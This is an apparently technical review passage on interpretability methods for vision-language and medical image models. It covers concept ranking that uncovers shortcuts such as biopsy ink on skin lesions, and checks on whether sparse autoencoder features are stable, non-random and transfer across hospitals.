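Before editing an image, a researcher has to decide what to change. SAE features can suggest hypotheses, and so can concept activation vectors, which are supervised directions that predate SAEs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates the use of concept activation vectors for generative VLMs. Its method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), tests the 20,000 most common English words, plus field-specific medical terms. VCR does not use an SAE, and a contrastive model supplies the labels for its vectors.

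1. *Label the images.* OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, compares each image i with each word k. The label is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

   yᵢₖ = cos(image i, word k)

2. *Find a direction for each word.* The researchers show each image to the VLM under study and save the activation at the last token of the prompt. These activations form the rows of a matrix A. A linear regression then finds the weights wₖ that best predict the labels, with a penalty that keeps the weights small:

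   wₖ = the w that minimises ‖Aw − yₖ‖² + λ‖w‖²

   Dividing wₖ by its length gives the concept's direction, vₖ.

3. *Measure the model's sensitivity.* The score Sᵢ is the log-probability of the answer "malignant" for image i, averaged over the L tokens in that word. The gradient ∇Sᵢ describes how the score responds to small changes in the activation, so the sensitivity to concept k is

   ψₖ = average over all images of ∇Sᵢ · vₖ

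4. *Test for significance.* The researchers repeat the process on resampled sets of images, test whether the average ψₖ differs from zero, and apply the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 20,000 words.

Like the 2018 method, VCR measures sensitivity, not the effect of removing a concept. In the earlier model with two numbers per activation, the gradient is (1, −0.5), so a concept with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is the effect of adding one unit of the concept, regardless of how much of it the image already contains.

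The significance threshold is also less strict than it looks. The spread of ψₖ across resampled image sets already estimates its uncertainty, but the t-test divides that spread by the square root of the number of repetitions. A concept whose average sensitivity equals its spread gets t = 5 after 25 repetitions and t = 10 after 100, and t = 10 easily passes the threshold. A researcher could therefore make a weak concept significant by resampling the same images more times.

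VCR is fast, however. Ranking 20,000 words on one graphics card took at most about 90 seconds, and it took only about 8 seconds longer than ranking 500. Most of the time is spent running the VLM on the images, which takes the same time for any number of words.

### Checking the method on drawn shapes

Janizek and colleagues tested whether VCR's scores reflect what a model uses by applying it to models whose training they controlled. They drew simple images with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green or square and circle, and fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open generative VLM, to label the images "positive" or "negative". By varying how often each feature appeared with each label, they created models that relied on the features to different degrees.

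The true effect of a feature was measured by comparing the probability of "positive" on images with and without it, using a test set in which all combinations were equally common. Across 800 cases, VCR's scores correlated with these effects at 0.53. For six of the eight pairs, the correlation was above 0.6. VCR failed on the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom, so it is a poor choice for testing a hypothesis about where a finding lies.

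The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. The words the researchers had expected to work for "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" were not significant, so they picked "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" from the highest-ranked words instead. With real medical images, nobody would know in advance which substitutes were right.

In this first test, a method that ignores the model's internals and only correlates OpenCLIP's labels with the model's answers did slightly better. Janizek and colleagues therefore built a harder test, in which a spurious feature's association with the label reverses between training and testing. In the training images, a reliable feature always went with "positive", while the spurious feature appeared on 10 percent of positives and 90 percent of negatives. A model trained on them should treat the spurious feature as evidence for "negative".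 In the test images, the spurious feature appeared on 80 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives.

VCR identified the direction of the spurious feature's effect correctly in 92 percent of 60 cases, compared with 18 percent for the method that doesn't use the model's internals. The test left out the two position pairs on which VCR had already failed. Because the feature and the answer "positive" occurred together, the method without internals reported the opposite of what the model had learned. The same error could occur when a hospital audits a model with its own X-rays, if a marker in the corner is correlated with pneumonia in those images but the model ignores it.

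### An open model as a stand-in

VCR needs gradients, which the companies behind most commercial models don't provide. This was a problem because Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain a behaviour of GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) had asked GPT-4o whether skin lesions were malignant. When they put labelled example images in the prompt, GPT-4o got better on patients with dark skin and worse on patients with light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain the change and suggested follow-up work on open models.

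Janizek and colleagues looked for an open model with the same symptom and found one, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They call it a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Researchers can read an open model's activations, compute gradients and get exact probabilities, whereas a commercial service may return only text.

The substitution yields only hypotheses about the closed model, since two models can show the same symptom for different reasons. Commercial models also respond differently from one another. Xu and colleagues found that when they added balanced examples, GPT-4o became more likely to call lesions on dark skin malignant, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's already strong tendency to do so weakened slightly.

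A researcher can test a closed model by editing images, which requires no access to the model's internals. After using an open model to find a cue that may matter, the researcher can add that cue to images and send them to the closed model. If the service returns only answers, the researcher can count how many change, although this misses effects too small to change an answer. Janizek and colleagues tested their edits only on the OpenFlamingo models, so we don't know whether GPT-4o relies on the same cues.

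### Purple dots, faces and scalps

VCR ranked concepts for OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct in four conditions (light or dark skin, with or without examples in the prompt). At least one of the concepts "Tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant" in every condition except light skin with examples. The images with the highest scores showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. Doctors mark lesions that worry them, so the ink is correlated with cancer even though it isn't a sign of the disease.

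This led to the hypothesis that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on dark skin with or without examples, but on light skin only without them. To test it, Janizek and colleagues used Gemini-3 to generate close-ups of skin without lesions, drew four purple dots at random places on each, and compared the model's log-probability for "malignant" with and without the dots. The results matched the prediction in all four conditions. This pattern would be unlikely if foreign marks just confused the model in general.

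However, the prompt asked about "this lesion" when the images contained no lesions. A dark dot on plain skin may look like a lesion, so the model could be diagnosing the dot instead of using it as a hint. The same purple also stands out less on dark skin than on light skin. Brown or green dots of the same size would have been useful controls, as would dots placed beside real lesions.

For a different model, OpenFlamingo-4B, VCR found that "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". The first three seemed to respond to images of faces and necks, and "hair" to images of scalps. Janizek and colleagues compared images of plain skin with images of skin on a face or scalp, and the model gave a significantly lower probability of malignancy for the face and scalp images. They describe this as a lower prediction for identical lesions in different places, but according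 to their methods, the skin images had no lesions. The p-values may also be too small, because they counted each image ten times, in slightly rotated or cropped versions.

On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts for "abnormal" was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The model could plausibly be using these as a shortcut, but the researchers didn't edit any X-rays to test this.

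### Both tests on aircraft

Few studies have tested the same hypothesis by both editing the image and altering the feature. Sharma did so for eight SAE features in a classifier of aircraft photographs built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a vision-only convolutional network. The classifier recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2 percent accuracy. The last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers per position, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these activations.

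Sharma chose the eight features by hand to cover different parts, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, the tests used the 50 patches on which it fired most strongly. The image test blurred either the patch itself or the 3 × 3 block around it, with a random part of the same photograph as the control. The feature test set the feature to zero, either at the one position or everywhere, with a random feature as the control. The table gives the average fall in the logit, the classifier's raw score, for the correct family:

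| Intervention by Sharma | Fall in logit, target | Fall in logit, control | Predictions changed, target (%) | Predictions changed, control (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |

Sharma concludes that the features point to regions that matter, but the evidence in those regions is spread over many features. The measurements support this. Blurring one patch lowered the feature's strength there by 0.310 on average, and blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered it by 1.578. The average strength must therefore have been at least 1.578, so the single-patch blur removed no more than a fifth of it. The single-patch blur still lowered the logit almost five times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere,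 so most of its effect must have reached the classifier through other features.

The two tests also ranked the features differently. Blurring had the largest effect for a feature that fires on flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. Blurring those regions lowered the logit by 5.8 and changed 54 percent of predictions. Suppressing the feature everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.012, the smallest drop among the eight features. Across the eight, the rank correlation between the effects of 3 × 3 blurring and of suppression everywhere was −0.07. So the size of a blurring effect did not predict how much the classifier used the feature that was used to choose the region.

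Some of the contrast comes from the design. The network averages the 49 positions after the layer that Sharma altered, so suppressing a feature at only one of them was bound to have a small effect. Both controls are also weak, since the random features were probably inactive and a random region may contain sky or runway. Blurring another part of the aircraft would have shown whether the part where the feature was active mattered more than the rest of the aircraft.

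### When the two tests agree or disagree

Suppose painting out a chest drain makes a VLM less likely to report a pneumothorax, removing a candidate feature for drains has the same effect, and the controls for both have no effect. Then the model very probably relies on drains, and the feature is probably part of how it does so. But the feature might instead respond to the dressing around the drain and affect the answer separately. This is unlikely if the feature stops activating when only the drain is painted out.

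A combined test can measure how much of the edit's effect passes through the feature. The researcher runs the model on the edited image but gives the feature the strengths it had on the original:

share carried by the feature = (score with the feature restored − score on the edited image) ÷ (score on the original − score on the edited image)

If the pneumothorax score is 2.0 on the original image and 0.5 on the edited one, the edit lowers the score by 1.5. If restoring the feature to its original value on the edited image raises the score to 1.7, it recovers 1.2 of that drop, so the feature accounts for 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 80 percent of the effect. An edited image and its original don't need to be aligned, unlike images of two different patients.

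If editing the image changes the output but removing the feature doesn't, as with most of the aircraft features, the visible region matters but the single feature hardly does. The concept may be spread over several features, or the edit may have changed something besides the concept. A cleaner edit can test the second possibility. Qin and colleagues warn that if the prediction for a generated image changes although the tissue shows no meaningful change, the classifier may be responding to something like staining or background texture. Traces left by the generator could also change the prediction.

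Removing the feature can also change the answer when editing the drain out of the image does not. If the feature still fires after the edit, it probably responds to something else, or part of the drain is still visible. If the feature stops firing and the answer stays the same, the model may have enough other evidence. In that case, the effect of removing the feature from the original image may have come from disturbing the activation, so matched controls are especially important.

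If neither intervention changes the output, the model probably doesn't use drains for that answer. This conclusion holds only if the edit actually removed the drain and an equally large edit to the lung does change the output.

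## Checking that the result is not made by the dictionary

An SAE produces a full dictionary from any activations it is trained on. Some of the features will fire on images that seem to have something in common, and a model asked to name those features will usually produce a name. Training a second SAE on the same activations from different random weights gives another dictionary, which may not contain a given feature from the first. Researchers therefore need to check that results about a named feature reflect the VLM and not the SAE.

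### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers can check whether an SAE has learned the right features only if they know what those features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations, each with 100 numbers and each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of SAE whose settings matched the data exactly, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time.

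When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

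These failures did not show up in the reconstruction error, which is discouraging for rare findings. Unlike findings in patients, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery even harder.

### Dictionaries that stay partly random

For a real model nobody has the list of true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with ones that they prevented from learning fully. They used three baselines:

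- *Frozen decoder.* The feature directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use each one.
- *Frozen encoder.* The weights that score each input stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a text-only language model. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured by detection scoring accuracy, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. When a classifier used a single feature to recognise a concept, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. On causal editing, measured with the RAVEL test of facts about cities, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

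These figures make the baselines look better than any one of them is, because different baselines supplied the best scores:

| BatchTopK SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

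The causal score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would presumably score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5. So the frozen decoder, whose directions are truly random, barely edited anything. The baseline that matched the trained SAE was the soft-frozen one, whose directions aren't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept's true direction, far above the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions in this model typically have.

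The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores barely differ between a partly learned dictionary and a fully learned one. It is weaker evidence that random directions do as well as learned ones. Across several layers, models and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three training runs each. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

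Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match items such as formal mathematical statements and biomedical terms. A trained SAE significantly outperformed a random one with the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied with it in the other.

The scores from Gemma don't transfer to VLMs, but the same problem probably arises there, because researchers used the same kind of detection scoring to name features of MAIRA-2 and MedCLIP. Korznikov and colleagues inspected SAEs for CLIP's image encoder only by eye. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than random ones, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of a random SAE when matching features to photographs, which shows that such a baseline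 is practical for images.

A researcher can test a specific hypothesis by repeating the whole search with each baseline, using the same X-rays, ranking and held-out patients. If the best pneumothorax feature has an AUROC of 0.85 in the trained SAE and 0.83 in an SAE with a frozen decoder, learning the decoder directions contributed little to the match. The VLM may still represent pneumothorax, because the baseline's encoder also learned from the VLM's activations, but the high AUROC is not evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

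### Models that never learned anything

Another baseline is an SAE trained normally, but on activations from a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this baseline with Pythia, a family of text-only language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several versions that had random weights. As a control, they ran the trained models on noise, replacing the vector for each word with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

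A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain words marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. For the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped at most layers, while those for the noise control were close to chance. For the smallest models, scores were noticeably lower with random weights than with trained weights.

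A network with random weights can produce features with good descriptions because the text already has structure, and the network preserves some of it. If every occurrence of "lung" enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "lung" even if the network has learned nothing about lungs. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, features responded to one or a few words at every depth.

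The study didn't test images, but an untrained image encoder probably preserves simple visual properties in a similar way. A pacemaker is a compact, very bright object on an X-ray, so an SAE trained on a random encoder might well have a feature that fits the label "pacemaker". Interstitial lung disease, a diffuse change in texture, seems less likely to stay recognisable after passing through a random network. If a feature from the real VLM scores no better than one from the same architecture with random weights, its score doesn't show that the VLM learned the concept.

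This baseline matters less for causal claims. A VLM with random weights doesn't write sensible reports, so a specific effect on a trained model's reports that is larger than the effect of matched controls must involve something the model learned.

### Matching features between training runs

SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so researchers usually pair the features of two runs by direction. They compute the cosine similarity of every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The average over the pairs is called stability:

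stability = (cos₁ + cos₂ + … + cos_F) ÷ F

where F is the number of features and cosⱼ is the similarity of feature j to its partner.

Pairing each feature with its closest remaining match can give a lower average cosine. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with features P and Q in the other run, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing A with P leaves B with Q, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P, for an average of 0.8.

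Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, applied this measure to SigLIP2, a contrastive VLM. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 features on the same embeddings of everyday photographs and captions. The average stability was only 0.16, but it rose to 0.92 when they kept just the 512 features with the highest average strength in each run. Those 512 features accounted for about 99 percent of total activation.

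They also varied the mixture of image and text embeddings used for training. The mixture affected how many image and text features the SAEs learned, but the most heavily used features stayed much the same.

Judging by the stability figures, the other 3,584 features had an average cosine of only about 0.05 with their partners, so most pairs were essentially unrelated. Some of these features may be dead, in which case they would stay close to their random starting directions. It is harmless for dead features to change between runs, but the group also contains rare, specific concepts, which Papadimitriou and colleagues say can change drastically.

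The ranking uses each feature's average strength over the whole collection. A feature that fires at strength 5 on 1 percent of X-rays averages 0.05, while a feature for ribs that fires at strength 1 on every X-ray averages 1. A feature for small pneumothoraces could therefore easily fall in the unstable group even if it fires strongly on the right patients. This is a problem for medicine, where rare findings are often the important ones. Training the SAE on a collection with more examples of the finding should help.

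### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have the same direction and still fire on different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore compares what happens to an image encoder's output when a researcher removes a feature and, separately, its partner from another run. The error is

error = sum of ‖second change − first change‖² ÷ sum of ‖first change‖²

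with the sums taken over a set of held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If removing the partner changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

The study trained five SAEs in each setting and sampled 128 features from each, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. DINOv2 is a vision-only encoder, while the SigLIP encoder comes from a contrastive VLM. The last column counts the features that passed with their partners in all four other runs:

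| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Passed in all other runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | Not reported |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

For layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary's size raised the share from 41 to 70 percent, so a wide dictionary may contain more concepts but fewer that another run would reproduce. The 41 percent comes from the setting used to develop the test, which makes the two figures slightly less comparable.

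None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. The dictionary of random directions never contained a feature with the same effect as a learned one, although such dictionaries may get respectable scores on standard tests. This test did not include the soft-frozen decoder, which did best on causal editing in the study by Korznikov and colleagues.

In DINOv2's layer 6, 512 pairs of features were similar both in the directions they add and in the weights that determine when they fire, but 208 of those pairs still failed. Replacing a poorly matched partner with a combination of features from the other SAE rarely helped, so the pairs didn't fail simply because the other SAE had split one feature into several.

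A passing pair has a reproducible effect, but the test does not establish its meaning. The study's check of whether features that passed kept their names in the other run was inconclusive because the available object labels covered too few features.

For a domain hypothesis, repeating the search and validation in each run is probably more useful than matching directions across runs. If four of five SAEs contain a feature that passes the same held-out tests for pneumothorax, the result doesn't depend on one lucky initialization. If only one does, the feature may still be real, because the other SAEs could have missed it, but the researcher has to correct for having searched five dictionaries.

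Some researchers are trying to make the dictionaries themselves more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder's single calculation with an optimisation that looks for the best set of features for each input. In four vision and language settings, directions agreed between runs 17.6 percent more than the average for six kinds of SAE, and firing strengths agreed 35.9 percent more. Agreement doesn't guarantee correct features, since a method could make the same mistake in every run, but this method also recovered the true directions almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings.

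### When a linear probe does better

If the concept is known in advance and labels exist, a linear probe usually detects it better than any single feature, because the probe is trained on the labels and can use the whole activation. Suppose a dictionary has separate features for left and right effusions, and half of the patients with an effusion have fluid on the left. Even if the left feature detects left effusions perfectly, its AUROC for effusion in general is only 0.75, whereas a probe can add the two directions together.

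*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons of SAEs with other methods, both on text-only language models. The first used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on the model's own activations, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels. The second tested how well each method detected 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including a probe and asking a language model directly, did better than the SAE.

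An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, as Peng and colleagues explain, but this doesn't fully account for the results. Because the encoder is not linear, its features could in principle make a concept easier for a simple classifier to find, even though some information is lost. The comparisons suggest that this seldom happens in practice, and Klotz and colleagues found the same for images.

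Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts, meaning ones that the researcher couldn't have named as the answer beforehand, even if the concepts themselves are familiar. An SAE gives the researcher thousands of candidates to search for those that predict the model's errors. Examples from Peng and colleagues include finding what makes readers click on a headline and finding spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes.

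This argument explains the poor results without disputing them, and it suggests using SAEs to find hypotheses and probes to help test them. For example, an SAE feature might point to a VLM's reliance on the text along the edge of an X-ray. The researcher then labels some images for edge text, trains a probe and tests the probe's direction alongside the SAE feature. If projecting out the probe's direction changes the diagnosis but removing the feature doesn't, the hypothesis may be right even though the feature captures too little of the concept.

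A probe's AUROC also helps in judging a feature. A feature's AUROC of 0.80 is good if the probe gets 0.82 on the same patients, but disappointing if the probe gets 0.97. Chest drains can inflate both AUROCs.

### Features that fail to fire

A feature's direction can closely match a concept's even if the feature never fires when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small artificial model that represented 22 concepts in eight numbers. It happened for 2 of the 22 concepts in a well-trained SAE and for 17 in a badly trained one.

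The failures in the good SAE arose because models with limited space sometimes store two concepts in opposite directions. Suppose the directions for pacemakers and scoliosis are exact opposites. If a researcher ignores the sign of the cosine, as is common, a feature pointing towards pacemakers matches both concepts perfectly. But the SAE sets negative scores to zero, so the feature fires for pacemakers and never for scoliosis. Removing the feature from an X-ray with scoliosis therefore does nothing, although subtracting its direction could still steer the model towards scoliosis. In a check on GPT-2, a small language model, only 7 of 83 concepts had a feature with a closely matching direction, and one of those 7 features failed to fire. Seven features are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but researchers can easily catch it by checking that a feature fires on labelled examples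 as well as that its direction fits.

In TopK SAEs, the cutoff causes another kind of silence. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that fires on a sentence also fires on a paraphrase of it, using GPT-2. They call this sensitivity. Common features had a sensitivity above 0.95. For rare ones, it fell as k increased:

| Features kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a very close cutoff |
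|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The width of the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error would have picked the SAE with the least reliable rare features.

The last column suggests the cause. At k = 128, the 128th and 129th scores were almost equal on more than half of the inputs, so a slight rewording could change which feature was kept. Features just above the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 percent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. Part of the decline may come from what the measure counts, because a larger k includes weak features that a smaller k would have excluded, and these are the easiest to lose. So the results don't mean that a small k would make the feature for a faint finding fire more reliably. Huang and colleagues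 also changed the training so that features active on a sentence tend to outrank their nearest competitors on its paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

A researcher can test whether a feature is stable by cropping the X-ray slightly, changing its brightness or using a second image of the same patient from the same day. If an effusion feature turns on and off under such changes, its failure to fire on a patient is weak evidence that the model didn't detect the fluid. This instability also makes ablation look less effective than it is. The feature's raw score before the cutoff shows whether it fell just short of firing or far short.

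### Whether benchmarks rank dictionaries consistently

Researchers often choose a type of SAE because it did well on a benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin repeated the tests on the same SAE, tracked scores during training, and used artificial data with known features.

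Two of the tests failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, scores an SAE by how much less biased a classifier becomes after removing features linked to gender or another irrelevant cue. In some common settings, the score fell as the SAE trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better. When many features were removed at once, SAEs with more accurate features tended to score lower.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four designs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-feature probing, a different design scored best in each of the three sets of runs. The most reliable test of concepts used probes on 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

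Chanin estimates that two single runs of the single-feature probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. In the comparison with frozen dictionaries by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained SAE and the best baseline differed by 0.03. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a noisy test may partly explain why the baselines looked so competitive.

SAEBench does not cover images, and no result here shows how reliable the corresponding tests for VLMs are. Researchers comparing SAE designs for a VLM should train each design several times and check that the ranking holds. For a hypothesis about one finding, the design's average rank matters much less than whether the feature passes its own tests.

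### What each check rules out

A feature labelled "pneumothorax" could pass every check in this table even if it detects chest drains, so these checks do not replace hard negatives or matching for confounders.

| Check on a pneumothorax feature | What a good result makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| It scores well above the best feature in each partly frozen dictionary | The score comes from searching a large dictionary, whatever its directions |
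| It scores well above the best feature from the same VLM with random weights | The feature reflects simple image properties that any network would preserve |
| Most other training runs contain a feature that passes the same tests | The feature is an accident of one random start |
| It detects the finding nearly as well as a linear probe | Most of the readable information about the finding lies outside the feature |
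| It keeps firing when the image changes slightly | Its silence on some patients is just a narrow miss at the cutoff |
| The SAE's design wins in repeated training runs | The design was chosen because of a lucky benchmark score |

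## Repeating the test on new hospitals and new models

A feature can pass every check in that table on X-rays from a single hospital and still depend on something particular to that hospital, such as its scanner or the patients it treats. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital won't reveal this dependence.

### What changes between hospitals

Scanners differ in sharpness, contrast and colour. Suppose a feature fires when its raw score is above 2, and scores average 3 on X-rays with an effusion and 1 on the others. If a new scanner lowers every score by 1.5, the feature stops firing on most effusions. The X-rays with an effusion still score higher than the rest, so lowering the threshold would fix this. The problem is worse when the type of scanner predicts disease. Hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so a feature that responds to portable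 images will appear to detect severe disease. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the feature will no longer distinguish severe cases from the rest.

Pathology laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible. If a laboratory always stains for the same time, some of its slides are darker because of the tissue itself, and a feature that responds to darkness may be mistaken for one that detects crowded nuclei. At a laboratory that stains for longer, the same feature may fire on healthy tissue.

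A feature can be less useful at a new hospital even when its AUROC stays the same, because its precision falls where the finding is rarer. If a feature fires on 80 percent of X-rays with an effusion and 10 percent of those without, its precision is 67 percent on a ward where 20 percent of patients have an effusion, but only 14 percent at a clinic where 2 percent do. The causes of a finding also vary between hospitals, so a feature for enlarged hearts will predict effusion well where heart failure causes most effusions, but poorly at a cancer hospital.

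Differences in labelling can lower a feature's score at a new hospital even if the feature works just as well there. Labels usually come from radiology reports, and radiologists at one hospital may mention every trace of pleural fluid while those at another mention only fluid that needs treatment. An effusion feature will then have a lower AUROC at the second hospital because small effusions are labelled as negatives. Having one radiologist relabel a few hundred X-rays from both hospitals would show whether the feature or the labels caused the drop.

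Models retain some information about where an image came from. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained linear probes on the embeddings of chest X-ray models. The probes could predict labels derived from how the files in IU-Xray are organised. These labels are not verified hospital names, so the result doesn't prove that the embeddings identify a hospital. Of the methods the researchers tried for removing this information, the one that removed the most also harmed the model's performance on its actual task the most.

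### Three kinds of transfer

"The feature transfers" can mean three things:

1. *The same feature works on new data.* The model, SAE, feature number and threshold stay fixed, and the feature still tracks its concept in images from another hospital.
2. *The same concept turns up in another model.* The second model needs its own SAE, so the researcher has to repeat the search and validation, and can then compare how strongly the two features fire on the same images.
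3. *The same intervention has the same effect elsewhere.* The researcher repeats the ablation or steering on the new hospital's images, with controls matched again on those images.

A feature could track effusion equally well at two hospitals while the model's reports depend on it at only one. This might happen if prompts at the other hospital include earlier reports that already mention the effusion.

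Researchers have shown the first kind of transfer for named features, but only in vision-only models. There is some evidence of the third kind in VLMs, though not for a domain concept. None of the studies discussed here shows the second kind for a domain concept. Training a new SAE on the same model doesn't count, because the model hasn't changed.

### Gleason patterns at other hospitals

The most thorough transfer test is on prostate cancer grading. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) built a vision-only grading system on UNI2-h, an encoder for tissue images. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides from PANDA, a public collection. A second network takes all of these features as input and predicts the Gleason pattern, from 3 to 5, of each small square of tissue.

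The feature names came from another collection, GleasonXAI, in which three pathologists had outlined structures on each tissue sample, such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands and cords of cancer cells. The researchers continued to train the SAE on 812 of these samples, along with a layer that predicted, from the features, what fraction of the pathologists had marked each square. Each feature had an adjustable gate for each structure, and a penalty kept most gates closed. A feature received a structure's name if its gate ended above 0.5. This gave 69 named features for six structures, with some features shared between structures.

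These features were shaped partly by the labels, so they are closer to supervised probes than to features an SAE finds by itself. Their transfer is weak evidence that unsupervised features would transfer too. Some of the names are also imprecise. Only 3 of the 12 features named for solid groups of tumour cells, and 1 of the 5 named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour), were more strongly associated with the structure they were named after than with any other.

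The researchers then kept the SAE, the feature names, the grading network and its thresholds unchanged. To map a structure in new tissue, they added up the strengths of that structure's named features in each square. The table gives the weighted kappa (κ) for grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Test data | What Zafeiriou and colleagues tested | Result |
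|---|---|---:|
| Biopsy patches from another hospital, 21 patients | Map of cribriform glands | AUROC 0.849 |
| 101 new tissue samples | Map of pattern 5, against each of six pathologists | AUROC 0.846 to 0.919 |
| 339 biopsies from the PAR collection, Leica scanner | Grade, against each of three pathologists | κ 0.746 to 0.804 |
| 323 of the same biopsies, Hamamatsu scanner | Grade, against each of three pathologists | κ 0.634 to 0.729 |

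The cribriform result is the clearest example of named features working at a new hospital. A network trained with the same labels on UNI2-h's full activations scored 0.822, and the map did about as well. With only 21 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984. The 101 tissue samples are new, but they may not come from a new site, because GleasonXAI includes 143 other samples from the same collection.

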